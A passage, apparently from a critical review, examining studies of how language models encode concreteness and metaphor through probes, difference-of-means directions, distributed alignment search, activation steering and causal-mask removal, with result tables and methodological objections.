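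The Wikipedia data may also have trained the regressor to use context. Frassinelli, Naumann and colleagues, in *Contextual Characteristics of Concrete and Abstract Words*, found that words tend to occur with others of similar concreteness. A regressor can therefore improve its estimate for an unfamiliar noun by averaging over the words around it. This explanation fits the early onset rather well, because two rounds of attention are enough to collect information about the individual words of a sentence, while working out that a roof on salaries is an upper limit presumably takes more processing. Literal sentences with abstract surroundings, such as "The committee postponed its decision about the roof", would help distinguish the explanations. If the estimate fell just as much there, it would be tracking the words around the noun. Ghosh and Jiang report no such test.

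Another concern is that the prompt asks for the noun's concreteness, so the model may compute an estimate that it would not compute while simply reading. Ghosh and Jiang found that the correlation with human ratings depended on the prompt's wording. It was about 0.98 when the noun was the last word of the prompt and about 0.80 when several words followed it, and they chose the prompt with the highest correlation. They don't report a version that repeats the noun without asking about concreteness. This concern is weaker if two layers are too few for the model to interpret the question, but then they are probably also too few for it to interpret the sentence, which makes it more likely that the surrounding words explain the result.

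There is evidence that models use information about concreteness when asked to rate it. Yao, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Encode Human-Aligned Representations of Semantic Concreteness?*, identified the neurons that contributed most to predicting concreteness and set their activations to zero. In Gemma2-9B-IT, the correlation between the model's ratings and human ones fell from 0.472 to 0.189, compared with 0.423 when they switched off random neurons. In Qwen3-8B, it fell from 0.740 to 0.660, compared with 0.695. These neurons therefore matter for answering a question about concreteness, but the experiment doesn't show whether they play any role when a model reads a metaphor such as "window of opportunity".

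A further weakness is that the regressor was trained on context-free ratings. "Window" had the same target value in every training sentence, including any figurative ones. The gap appears even though the regressor wasn't trained to produce it, which supports the method. But Ghosh and Jiang acknowledge that the estimates were not checked against human judgments of the nouns in context. They respond that the predictions have a correlation of about 0.98 with human ratings, but that figure comes from the prompts without a sentence, so it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate in context.

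Montefinese and colleagues' ratings would allow at least a partial check, although they leave out idioms. The training labels are also less certain for some words. *Beyond concreteness* points out that average ratings hide disagreement about words in the middle of the scale, such as "game" and "side", which people can take in a concrete or abstract sense.

### Concreteness and figurative use can come apart

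Ghosh and Jiang state that being less concrete is not equivalent to being figurative. A word can become less concrete without becoming figurative, as "root" does in mathematics. Montefinese and colleagues found that the concreteness of English words that occurred in only one sense varied by less than 1 point on a 7-point scale, on average, compared with 3.89 points for words that occurred in five senses. Concreteness therefore generally changes with a word's sense, whether or not the new sense is figurative. For this reason, Ghosh and Jiang removed the 14 sentences with an ordinary abstract sense.

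The removal does not help with the reverse case, a figurative use that stays concrete. "The bear is a whale", a sentence used by Li and colleagues, compares two big animals by size, which is visible, so there is little reason to expect a drop in concreteness. Such sentences were unlikely to be among the 500 pairs, because Ghosh and Jiang asked GPT-5.1 for less concrete uses and told the annotators to reject any figurative sentence in which the noun was not less concrete. The experiment can therefore show that the hidden states reflect a drop in concreteness where there is one, but not what share of metaphors involves a drop. Ghosh and Jiang reply that they meant to study cases in which figurative meaning and lower concreteness go together, and that they do not claim to reduce figurative meaning to concreteness.

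### One direction for the later layers

The second half of the study asks how the models represent concreteness. Ghosh and Jiang took 2,256 Wikipedia sentences whose noun had a rating of at least 4 and 2,116 whose noun had a rating of at most 2. For every layer they computed the difference-of-means direction *w*(ℓ) between the two groups, again using the last token of the prompt. They stacked these vectors into a matrix and applied singular value decomposition, which finds the unit vector *u* that makes the following sum as large as possible:

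Σ_ℓ (*w*(ℓ) · *u*)²

Here *u* is the single direction that best fits the difference vectors of all the layers together. They scored each sentence by projecting its hidden state onto *u*.

Ghosh and Jiang used AUROC to measure how well this number separates literal from figurative sentences in the 500 pairs. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen literal sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen figurative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. It reached about 0.90 from the middle layers onwards in all four models, although the rise began earlier in GPT-OSS-20B. Ghosh and Jiang conclude that models compress concreteness into one direction in their later layers.

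The success of a single direction is notable, but two details of the method weaken the conclusion. First, the terms of the sum are squared, so layers with long difference vectors have the most influence on *u*. Second, hidden states usually grow longer with depth, as each layer adds to the running sum, and Ghosh and Jiang don't mention rescaling them. The direction may fit the later layers partly because it comes mainly from them. An early layer could have a different direction of its own that works equally well.

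Ghosh and Jiang also tested two, three and four directions, and AUROC fell. They take this as further evidence for a single dimension. But they averaged the scores over the directions, and averaging a good score with less relevant ones usually makes it worse. A classifier that could weight the directions might have matched or beaten the single direction.

Probes trained separately on each layer give somewhat different results. In *Distinguishing Concreteness Differences in LLM Representations via Linear Probing* (2026), linear probes on Qwen3 and Gemma3 models separated very abstract from very concrete words with high accuracy in the shallow layers. Overall, accuracy rose quickly in the early layers, peaked in the middle and declined towards the end. Linear probes can thus detect concreteness early, and these results don't suggest that the late layers represent it more clearly.

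### Detecting figurative language with the direction

Ghosh and Jiang then used the direction to classify nouns as literal or figurative in six existing datasets, each balanced between the two. They didn't train it on any of these datasets. For comparison, they trained a classifier on each dataset, using all 4,096 numbers of Llama's last hidden state. The table gives AUROC in per cent for Llama-3.1-8B.

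| Figure | Dataset | Concreteness direction | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idiom | MAGPIE | 95.2 | 98.5 |
| Idiom | EPIE | 95.3 | 99.2 |
| Metaphor | VUA | 95.7 | 97.6 |
| Metaphor | MUNCH | 93.2 | 95.1 |
| Metonymy | ConMeC | 60.2 | 62.6 |
| Metonymy | MetFuse | 85.7 | 96.3 |

On metaphor, the direction is almost as good as the trained classifier, and it also scores between 92.0 and 96.7 in the other three models. Ghosh and Jiang report that the direction reaches more than 95% of the trained classifier's performance on every dataset, but on MetFuse it reaches only 89%. The comparison also slightly favours the direction, because they applied it at layer 20, where it works well, but trained the classifier on the last layer. A classifier trained at layer 20 might have scored higher.

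Metonymy is a good test because the word still refers to something fairly concrete, such as the members of a church. A measure of concreteness should therefore do badly on it, and it does on ConMeC. But the trained classifier also does badly there, which suggests that this dataset is simply hard. MetFuse is more informative because the trained classifier detects a difference there that the concreteness direction only partly captures. The hidden states must therefore contain information about figurative use beyond concreteness.

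The direction ranks a literal noun in VUA above a metaphorical one 95.7% of the time, which is surprisingly high for a measure of concreteness. Many nouns, such as "justice", are abstract even in their literal use, and a classifier that went by concreteness alone should mistake them for figurative nouns. VUA's literal nouns come from ordinary texts and presumably include many of this kind. Ghosh and Jiang don't report how well the static ratings would do by themselves. Unlike the 500 pairs, VUA's literal and metaphorical examples also don't have to contain the same nouns, so the direction may benefit from differences between the nouns that have little to do with how a writer used them.

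### Steering rewrites

The best answer to the worry about the prompt comes from an experiment that does not mention concreteness. Ghosh and Jiang asked each model to rewrite a sentence clearly and naturally. During the rewriting, they added a multiple of the direction to the hidden state at one layer, between 60% and 70% of the way through the network:

*h*_steered = *h* + α*u*

Setting α to 40 pushed towards the concrete end and was meant to produce literal rewrites, while −40 was meant to produce figurative ones. Two people judged 100 rewrites for each setting, and the table shows how many were of the intended kind.

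| Model | Literal to figurative, unsteered | Literal to figurative, steered | Figurative to literal, unsteered | Figurative to literal, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 12 | 42 | 71 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 10 | 45 | 68 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0 | 9 | 52 | 67 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0 | 15 | 39 | 75 |

Steering along the concreteness direction changed the rewrites both ways, which shows, as the regressors could not, that this direction can influence text the model writes for another purpose. It doesn't follow that the model relies on the direction without steering. The result also concerns the later layers, so it doesn't affect the claim about layer 2.

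Ghosh and Jiang conclude that making text literal is easier than making it figurative. The difference is smaller than it looks, because the models often produced literal rewrites without steering. Compared with the unsteered rewrites, the gain is 15 to 36 sentences in one direction and 9 to 15 in the other. Li and colleagues steered along a direction computed from metaphorical and literal sentences, and found that making text figurative was easier.

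The examples raise doubts about whether the direction works through the concreteness of nouns. Llama rewrote a sentence about a woman struggling with a heavy door as "The heavy door battled her attempts to push it open". The door is equally concrete in both sentences, and the figurative word is the verb. In another rewrite, a dirt path "marched the hikers through the forest". In a rewrite towards literal language, an apology previously described as a bridge "provided a way to heal their relationship". An annotator following the metaphor identification procedure would probably mark "heal" as metaphorical, since its more basic meaning concerns the body. Ghosh and Jiang concede that the direction may include other properties that tend to accompany concreteness.

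Ghosh and Jiang also report no control with random directions, and higher values of α often produced noise. Liu and colleagues, a team that includes both of them, did run this control in their multilingual steering experiments. In most cases a random vector hardly changed how often the intended figure of speech appeared. But for Qwen3-8B in English, it raised the rate from 10.2% to 13.8%, while the estimated direction raised it to 21.9%. An increase of that size from a random vector would account for a fair part of the 9 to 15 figurative rewrites per hundred that the concreteness direction produced.

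## The view that metaphor is a direction that can be steered

Ghosh and Jiang derived their steering direction from concreteness ratings, so they had to test its effect on figurative language separately. Li and colleagues instead estimated a direction from metaphorical and literal sentences. They conclude that models hold a general concept of metaphor in a small part of their hidden states, and that changing this part changes how a model labels a sentence and explains a word.

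### Simple sentences and three tasks

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used short factual statements to find a direction for truth in Llama 2 models. Li and colleagues followed their method, which calls for short sentences with identical grammar. For nouns, they had ChatGPT shorten human-written metaphors from an earlier dataset to the form "The book is a puzzle", which gave 130 sets of sentences. For adjectives, they turned 100 adjective-noun pairs into sentences like "The welcome is warm". A third, much larger dataset contains literal and metaphorical uses of adjectives ("warm coffee" and "warm welcome"), sorted into eight domains such as temperature, taste and depth.

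In the identification task, the model receives four labelled examples and then labels a new sentence "literal" or "metaphoric". In the interpretation task, it labels a paraphrase of a metaphor "apt" or "inapt". "The politician is transparent" is an apt paraphrase of "The politician is glass" and an inapt one of "The politician is a wall". In the generation task, the model completes a text such as "The lamp was bright. The meaning of 'bright' is:", and its prompt contains neither pair of labels.

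Li and colleagues used instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Identification accuracy was between 65% and 93%, except that Gemma 2 27B scored only 46% on the eight domains. They left it out of that part.

### The hidden state at the full stop

In the patching experiment with "The skin is dry" and "The wit is dry", replacing a hidden state strongly affected the label at three places. Two were predictable: the noun that differs between the sentences, and the colon at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to write its answer. The third was the last word of the sentence together with its full stop.

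Marks and Tegmark had found the same pattern for truth. When they replaced hidden states for the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" with those for a true one about Toronto, the replacements at the last word and the full stop strongly affected whether the model answered "TRUE" or "FALSE". They suggest that the full stop stores a summary of the statement, and Li and colleagues propose the same for metaphoricity. This is plausible in a decoder-only model, where the full stop is the first token that can draw on the complete sentence. In Llama-3.1-8B the effect was strongest at layer 11 of 32.

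Li and colleagues made each patching map from a single pair of sentences, so the maps alone don't show how general the pattern is. But the team also plotted the states at the full stop for many sentences, using the two dimensions along which those states vary most. In these plots, a straight line roughly separates the metaphorical sentences from the literal ones, for both nouns and adjectives.

### Adding a vector and replacing a component

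The first of their two steering methods uses the difference-of-means direction:

*h*_steered = *h* + α(μ_met − μ_lit)

Here *h* is the hidden state at the full stop, μ_met and μ_lit are the average states for metaphorical and literal sentences, and α sets the strength. With α = 1, the method shifts every state by the distance between the two averages. Swapping the averages steers the state in the literal direction.

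The averages may differ in more than metaphoricity, and this method adds all of the difference. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced, changes only a learned part of the state:

*h*_steered = *h* − α*RR*ᵀ*h* + α*RR*ᵀμ_target

The *k* columns of the matrix *R* are mutually perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the subspace. Multiplying *h* by *R*ᵀ gives its *k* coordinates in the subspace, and multiplying these by *R* converts them back into a vector with as many entries as *h*. *RR*ᵀ*h* is therefore the part of *h* that lies in the subspace. The second term of the formula removes this part, and the third adds the corresponding part of the average state for the target class, metaphorical or literal, leaving the rest of *h* unchanged.

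Suppose a hidden state has three numbers, *h* = (2, 1, 5), and the subspace is the single direction *r* = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The coordinate of *h* along *r* is 0.6 · 2 + 0.8 · 1 = 2, so the part to remove is 2*r* = (1.2, 1.6, 0). If the metaphorical average is (6, 3, 1), its coordinate is 0.6 · 6 + 0.8 · 3 = 6, and the part to insert is 6*r* = (3.6, 4.8, 0). With α = 1, the result is:

(2 − 1.2 + 3.6, 1 − 1.6 + 4.8, 5) = (4.4, 4.2, 5)

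The coordinate along *r* has gone from 2 to 6, and the third number has not changed. If the literal average is (2, 2, 4), the difference-of-means method would instead add (4, 1, −3) and give (6, 2, 2), which also changes the third number.

To learn *R*, Li and colleagues repeatedly swapped the subspace part between metaphorical and literal sentences and adjusted *R* so that the swap made the model more likely to give the opposite label. They kept the model's own weights fixed. The subspaces had 16 or 32 dimensions, compared with 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B.

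### How often the labels change

The standard score for DAS is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of held-out sentences whose label flips as predicted after the replacement. A replacement that does nothing scores about 0, not 0.5. The table shows this score for a subspace trained on all eight adjective domains together. It also shows repair rates, the percentage of wrongly labelled sentences that each method steered to the correct label.

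| Model | DAS success | Repaired by difference of means | Repaired by DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.81 | 75% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 54% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.64 | 57% | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.71 | 64% | 45% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 0.69 | 72% | 61% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.83 | 62% | 61% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.84 | 88% | 91% |

Replacing 16 or 32 dimensions at one token flips between 64% and 84% of the labels. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of the information must be elsewhere. Neither method is clearly better at repair, since the margin of error is about 10 points either way. The term "repair" also overstates the result. There are only two labels and the researcher knows which one is right, so any push strong enough to reverse a wrong answer counts as a repair, even though the model has not become better at recognising metaphors.

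To test whether the subspace is general, Li and colleagues also trained a separate one for each domain. In all seven models, the general subspace did better than the domain-specific one on all eight domains. They took this as evidence for a general concept of metaphor, but the general subspace had been trained on far more sentences. As a control, they retrained the general subspace for Gemma 2 9B on a sample the size of the smallest domain's training set, 255 sentences.

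| Domain | Llama 3.1 8B, domain-specific | Llama 3.1 8B, general | Gemma 2 9B, domain-specific | Gemma 2 9B, general, matched sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Depth | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.86 |
| Light | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Strength | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Substance | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Taste | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Temperature | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
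| Texture | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

With the smaller sample, the general subspace still did better in six of the eight domains, though the difference for substance was within the margin of error. The domain-specific subspace was clearly better for light and temperature. If the 255 sentences are the total, the larger amount of training data explains only part of the general subspace's advantage. The paper's wording could also mean 255 from each domain, in which case the general subspace still had about eight times as much data as each domain-specific one.

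Even if the general subspace clearly performed best, it might not contain anything that the domains share. With 16 dimensions, it could use a separate pair for each of the eight domains and still work in all of them. Training on seven domains and testing on the eighth would help to exclude this possibility. Li and colleagues tested on new sentences, but they had already trained the general subspace on other sentences from the same domains.

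### Why a good classifier can steer badly

The weights of a linear probe are a vector too, and a researcher can add it to hidden states just like a difference of means. Li and colleagues fitted probes by logistic regression, the usual method for training a linear classifier, and compared the two directions on the identification task. They measured the normalised indirect effect (NIE), which is based on *D*, the model's probability for "metaphoric" minus its probability for "literal", averaged over a class of sentences. For steering towards metaphor:

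NIE = (*D*_steered − *D*_lit) / (*D*_met − *D*_lit)

*D*_lit and *D*_met are the averages for literal and metaphorical sentences without steering, and *D*_steered is the average for the literal sentences with it. If *D* is normally −0.8 for literal sentences and 0.6 for metaphorical ones, and steering raises the literal average to −0.1, the effect is 0.7/1.4, or 0.5. An effect of 0 means that nothing changed, and 1 means that the model now treats the literal sentences like metaphorical ones. These are the effects on adjectives:

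| Model | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.051 | 0.471 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.028 | 0.168 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.095 | 0.449 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 0.178 | 0.292 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.054 | 0.578 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.084 | 0.503 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.211 | 0.097 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.774 | 0.387 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, the difference of means has nine times the effect, which seems odd when a straight line can almost separate the two classes. Marks and Tegmark explain how this can happen. Suppose metaphoricity shifts the hidden states along one direction, and an unrelated feature, such as topic, varies along another that is not at right angles to it. The variation in topic then interferes with classification. Logistic regression compensates by turning its weights away from the topic direction, which improves classification but means the weights no longer point from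 one class towards the other.

A small example shows how far apart the two directions can be. Suppose the class averages differ by (1, 2), and within each class the first number has a variance of 0.25 and the second a variance of 4. A classifier that allows for this noise divides each difference by the corresponding variance, which gives (1/0.25, 2/4) = (4, 0.5). It weights the first number eight times as heavily as the second, even though the second differs more between the classes. Steering with this vector moves the hidden state only 0.55 times as far along the line between the averages as an equally long push along (1, 2) would. The push has even less effect if later layers respond mainly to the second number.

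Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether the directions that best detect truthfulness and sentiment also steer them best. They built a series of directions ranging from a classifier that allows for noise to the difference of means, and scaled each push to disturb the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. For truthfulness, the best classifier reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 but had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, the best classifier steered about as well as the difference of means.

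The explanation is sound, but it may not account for the whole gap in Llama-3.1-8B, where logistic regression has just 11% of the effect. Li and colleagues don't report the length of the vector they added for logistic regression, and a shorter vector would also have a weaker effect. The two directions are also sometimes nearly the same. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared them for compassion and found average cosine similarities of 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty in the Qwen model, where the classes overlapped more, the similarity was 0.80. Metaphorical and literal sentences hardly overlap in Li and colleagues' plots, so one might expect similar directions here too.

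The Gemma models are a further complication, since logistic regression had about twice the effect of the difference of means in both, which Li and colleagues do not discuss. Their test sets were also small. Steering along the difference of means flipped the labels of five of the seven literal adjective sentences that Llama-3.1-8B had labelled correctly, and two of 18 for the 70B model.

### A metaphorical reading or the answer "metaphoric"

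All these results come from prompts that ask the model for a label. Each prompt gives four labelled sentences before the fifth, so the model may already be computing its answer at the fifth sentence's full stop. If so, the subspace could encode the answer "metaphoric" rather than a metaphorical reading of the sentence. Li and colleagues do not test this alternative directly.

The direction that DAS finds could well control the model's choice of the next word rather than its understanding of "dry". *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark for methods of this kind, describes the training loss as a comparison between the model's output after the swap and the output the researcher wants. In this study, the output is one of two labels, so training will find any direction that makes the model switch between them.

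Several results that seem to support a general concept of metaphor would also be expected if the subspace represented the model's answer. The two labels are the same in all eight domains, so a subspace for the answer should generalise across them, and pooling the domains should make it easier to find. The answer could also explain transfer between word classes, because the model chose between "literal" and "metaphoric" for both nouns and adjectives. In Llama-3.1-8B, the difference-of-means direction from noun sentences had an effect of 0.666 on literal adjective sentences, compared with 0.471 for the direction from adjective sentences.

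Difference-of-means steering also changed the answers in the interpretation task, which uses different labels. But the steering direction in that task runs from inapt to apt paraphrases, and both kinds are paired with a metaphor. The direction therefore concerns whether a paraphrase is right, so it can't show that the models represent metaphoricity.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the general subspace flipped 97% of the labels for strength but only 50% for clarity. This is some evidence that the subspace holds more than the answer, because a pure answer signal should work about equally well in every domain, unless the model's confidence in its answers differed between domains.

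A better test would replace the labels with "A" and "B", and swap what they stand for in half of the prompts. Moving the subspace towards the metaphorical average should then produce whichever letter stands for metaphor in that prompt if the subspace holds a metaphorical reading, but keep favouring one letter if it holds the answer. Marks and Tegmark took a different precaution for their plots of true and false statements, leaving out the labelled examples so that nothing prepared the model to judge truth.

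### Steering the explanation of a word

The generation task is the closest Li and colleagues come to such a test. They took the direction and the subspace from the labelling task and applied them at every token the model wrote while explaining an adjective. Another model, Qwen 2.5 72B, judged whether each explanation gave a literal or a metaphorical sense, and any text that repeated a word three or more times counted as a failure. The table shows the percentage of explanations that changed to the intended sense at α = 5, the value that worked best on average.

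| Model | To metaphorical, difference of means | To metaphorical, DAS | To literal, difference of means | To literal, DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 33 | 12 | 25 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44 | 34 | 3 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34 | 28 | 15 | 16 |
| Mistral 7B | 52 | 19 | 28 | 10 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 38 | 16 | 24 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26 | 47 | 21 | 12 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 29 | 15 | 8 | 19 |

Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B explained "icy" in a sentence about pavement as "extremely cold and slippery". Steering with either method changed the explanation to "extremely cold and unfriendly". Steering with the difference of means also changed the explanation of "clear", describing a broth, from "transparent and free from impurities" to "transparent and easy to understand".

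These changes partly answer the objection about labels. The model was not choosing between "literal" and "metaphoric", and there is no obvious reason why a signal that only selected one of those words would make it describe a pavement as unfriendly. However, the direction might still represent the word "metaphoric", and steering strongly towards that word could also produce figurative language.

The strength of the push is a separate problem. At α = 1, which was enough to change labels, the difference of means made only 3% of explanations metaphorical in Llama 3.1 70B and 8% in Qwen 2.5 72B. At α = 5, the DAS formula moves a component well past the target average instead of setting it to that average. In the example with three numbers, the coordinate along *r* would go from 2 to 2 + 5 · (6 − 2) = 22, although the metaphorical average is 6. Hidden states that extreme may never occur in normal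 use. Li and colleagues report no control with random directions, so it is unclear how many explanations would have changed under a push of this size in any direction. They suggest that the concept they found may be adapted to classification, and that the models might have another one for generation.

The judge's instructions also define a metaphorical meaning broadly, as an abstract, figurative or emotional property. A direction that made explanations more emotional or abstract would pass the judge's test, and it would be similar to the concreteness direction. "Unfriendly" is also an established sense of "icy", so steering may have led the model to pick a different familiar sense of the word, which is a simpler task than reading a sentence metaphorically.

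Steering with the difference of means moved all seven models more easily towards metaphor than towards literal language. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because "warm coffee" can be read metaphorically by imagining the coffee as a person, whereas a literal "warm welcome" makes little sense. One of the rare successes in steering towards the literal fits this. When DAS steered the explanation of "smooth" in "smooth player", the model produced "having a flat, even surface, and not necessarily emotionally complex".

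### Steering across languages

The objection about labels applies less to the multilingual steering experiments by Liu and colleagues. They computed difference-of-means directions from figurative sentences and literal image captions, without training the model to prefer a label. They then added the direction while the model continued a caption, such as one about a boy who has just hit a baseball. Another model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, judged whether the continuation contained the intended figure of speech. The experiments covered metaphor, idiom, irony and sarcasm in English, Chinese, Bengali, Spanish, Italian and German. They used Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B.

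Steering with a direction from one language raised the share of continuations in another language that used the intended figure of speech from 12.1% to 20.4%, on average across 408 combinations of model, figure and language pair. The increase was largest for metaphor. The share rose by a statistically significant amount in 233 combinations and fell by a significant amount in six.

| Figure | Unsteered | Steered with another language's direction |
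|---|---|---|
| Metaphor | 32.2% | 49.4% |
| Idiom | 5.8% | 11.4% |
| Irony | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Sarcasm | 1.3% | 2.3% |

Steering had little effect on sarcasm, or on Bengali in most of the models. In Qwen3-8B, directions from other languages slightly reduced figurative language in Bengali. The direction from Bengali was the most effective of all in the other languages, so a poor Bengali direction can't be the reason. Qwen3-8B may be bad at writing figurative Bengali, since it produced the intended figure of speech in only 20.8% of its Bengali texts when the prompt explicitly asked for it, compared with 61.1% for Ministral-3-8B.

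Steering also made the text less coherent. Averaged over all languages and figures of speech, it raised the share of Qwen3-8B's continuations that contained the intended figure from 8.5% to 20.0%, but it also raised the share that were largely incoherent from 1.5% to 20.9%.

To find out what the languages share, Liu and colleagues replaced each language's own direction with the average of the other languages' directions. The average worked at least as well in 15 of 24 combinations of model and language. They then removed the component along this average from each language's own direction, and the remainder was less effective than the full direction in all 24 combinations. For English metaphors in Qwen3-8B, the English direction raised the rate by 29.6 points and the average of the others raised it by 53.8, while the remainder lowered it by 7.6.

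But the shared component may not be metaphor. Image captions are a genre of their own, so steering away from them could produce livelier writing of any kind. Liu and colleagues got much of the same effect when they steered towards one figure with directions from the other figures. The average rate for English and Chinese was 16.1% without steering, 22.8% with the other figures' directions and 25.3% with the figure's own direction. For Chinese metaphor, the other figures' directions did better in three of the four models. Liu and colleagues also replaced the captions with literal sentences from the same collections as the figurative ones, and had the models continue ordinary sentences instead of captions. The average gain for metaphor then fell from 5.8 points to −1.8 in Qwen3-8B, but rose slightly in Llama-3.1-8B, from 4.8 to 6.0.

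A small pilot study with Qwen3-8B controls for genre and meaning much better. DeepSeek-v4-flash wrote pairs of metaphorical and literal sentences with roughly the same meaning, such as "His words were daggers to her heart" and "His words deeply hurt her emotionally". Directions from 50 English pairs raised the rate of metaphors in English continuations from 30% to 76%, and directions from 50 Chinese pairs raised it to 83%. In Chinese continuations, the rate rose from 49% to 83% with the English pairs and to 86% with the Chinese ones. DeepSeek also judged the results, so the direction may partly reflect what that model labels as metaphor. But if the example is typical, a preference for abstract words is unlikely to explain the increase, because "daggers" and "heart" are more concrete than anything in the literal version.

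## The view that later words carry the metaphorical reading

In "The key was rusty, but it opens new possibilities", nothing before the comma suggests that the key is metaphorical. By the time a decoder-only model reaches "possibilities", it has computed the hidden state of "key" at every layer and cannot revise it. In *Mechanistic Insights into Deferred Semantic Drift in LLMs*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that this state holds both meanings at once, and that certain attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention module, retrieve the meaning that fits when the model processes a later word such as "possibilities". They call this process deferred semantic drift.

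This account must be partly true, because only hidden states in the ending or after it can reflect what the ending says. It also fits the patching result of Li and colleagues, in which the label depended heavily on the states at the last word and the full stop. But the proposed mechanism, in which later words get the metaphorical meaning from "key" itself and particular attention heads carry it, needs evidence.

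### Sentence pairs with different endings

Zeng and colleagues used ChainNet, which records how a word's senses are related, to choose 4,090 words with clearly distinct literal and metaphorical senses. For each word, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote two sentences with the same opening and different endings. The literal partner of the sentence above was "The key was rusty and no longer fit the lock". Human annotators checked every pair for grammar, naturalness and the intended sense.

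The shared opening improves on Ghosh and Jiang's study, whose sentences could differ in everything except the noun. But some of the published examples are doubtful. The opening "After the loud and sudden bang" leads either to fireworks in the night sky or to a new business that became an overnight success. "Loud and sudden" suggests an actual noise, and the business ending does little to change that. In "The anchor was heavy, yet her unwavering hope served as one", the anchor is still a heavy object, and the metaphorical word is "one". If many pairs are like this, the experiments often compare the same literal word followed by different topics.

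### No change at the ambiguous word

The first measurement compared the hidden states of the ambiguous word in the two sentences of a pair. Their average cosine similarity stayed near 1 at every layer. The architecture guarantees this result because the two sentences are identical up to and including that word, so it isn't evidence for Zeng and colleagues' hypothesis. They acknowledge that the architecture dictates the result but still present it as evidence.

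Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, used probes to test how much this limitation matters. In five-word sentences, probes on a Llama model's state for an earlier word had great difficulty predicting whether a later noun was animate, while probes on BERT's states did well at every position. The two models' states worked about equally well for predicting how concrete people find a word in its sentence. Presumably the word itself and the text before it are enough to determine most of those ratings, though they can't determine the meaning of "key" when the deciding words come last.

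### Lifting the causal mask

A decoder-only model enforces its one-way attention with a causal mask. In each attention head, every token has a query vector, a key vector (the name has nothing to do with the example) and a value vector. The weight that token *t* gives to token *s* is:

α(t → s) = softmax(*q*_t · *k*_s / √d + M(t, s))

Here *q* and *k* are the query and key vectors, *d* is the number of entries in a key vector, and softmax converts the scores for all tokens into nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The mask *M* is 0 if *s* is *t* or an earlier token. If *s* comes later, *M* is −∞, which makes the weight 0.

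Zeng and colleagues set the attention mask M to 0 for the ambiguous word, so the word could attend to the whole sentence. They call this a non-causal oracle and use it only for diagnosis. If the model can represent the two meanings of "key" differently, the difference should now appear at the word itself.

They measured the difference by cosine similarity and by the Wasserstein distance, which compares two sets of vectors. For sets of equal size, one pairs each vector in the first set with one in the second so that the average distance within the pairs is as small as possible:

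W₁ = min over all pairings π of (1/n) Σᵢ |aᵢ − b_π(i)|

Suppose the vectors are single numbers, and the sets are {0, 4} and {1, 6}. Pairing 0 with 1 and 4 with 6 gives an average difference of 1.5. The other pairing gives 4.5, so the distance is 1.5.

Removing the mask moved the literal and metaphorical states of the ambiguous word far apart. On both measures, they were farthest apart at about layers 11 to 22 of a Gemma model whose layers the paper numbers up to 43. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the model can distinguish the meanings and that only the mask prevents it from doing so at the word itself.

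However, this separation may have nothing to do with metaphor. Once "key" can attend to the ending, its state takes in information from "lock" in one sentence and "possibilities" in the other. Two literal endings, such as "no longer fit the lock" and "had fallen behind the sofa", would also separate the states. Zeng and colleagues report no comparison of this kind, so it is unclear how much of the distance is due to the metaphor. Mao and colleagues did not report one either when they compared the two uses of "wash" in BERT.

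Another difficulty is that the model never attended to later words during training. In *LLM2Vec*, BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues (2024) removed the mask for all tokens in several decoder-only models and measured how well the resulting vectors represented texts. They also tried giving each word access to what follows it by entering the text twice and using only the states from the second copy, where every word can attend to the complete first copy with the mask in place. The table shows the models' average scores over 56 datasets without any extra training.

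| Model | Ordinary attention | Mask lifted | Text entered twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 43.98 | 30.56 | 45.32 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.46 | 46.86 | 50.26 |

Removing the mask clearly damaged the Llama model but not Mistral, and BehnamGhader and colleagues suspect that Mistral's developers used some two-way attention in training. In two other Llama models, the hidden states with and without the mask had little similarity at almost every layer. BehnamGhader and colleagues did not test Gemma, so it is unclear which of these models it resembles.

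Extra training does not fully solve the problem either. Feng and colleagues found that Llama models adapted to two-way attention represented later context better but used earlier context less. *Causal2Vec* (2025), which describes a way to get text embeddings from decoder-only models without removing the causal mask, also warns that switching to two-way attention may compromise what a model learned in training.

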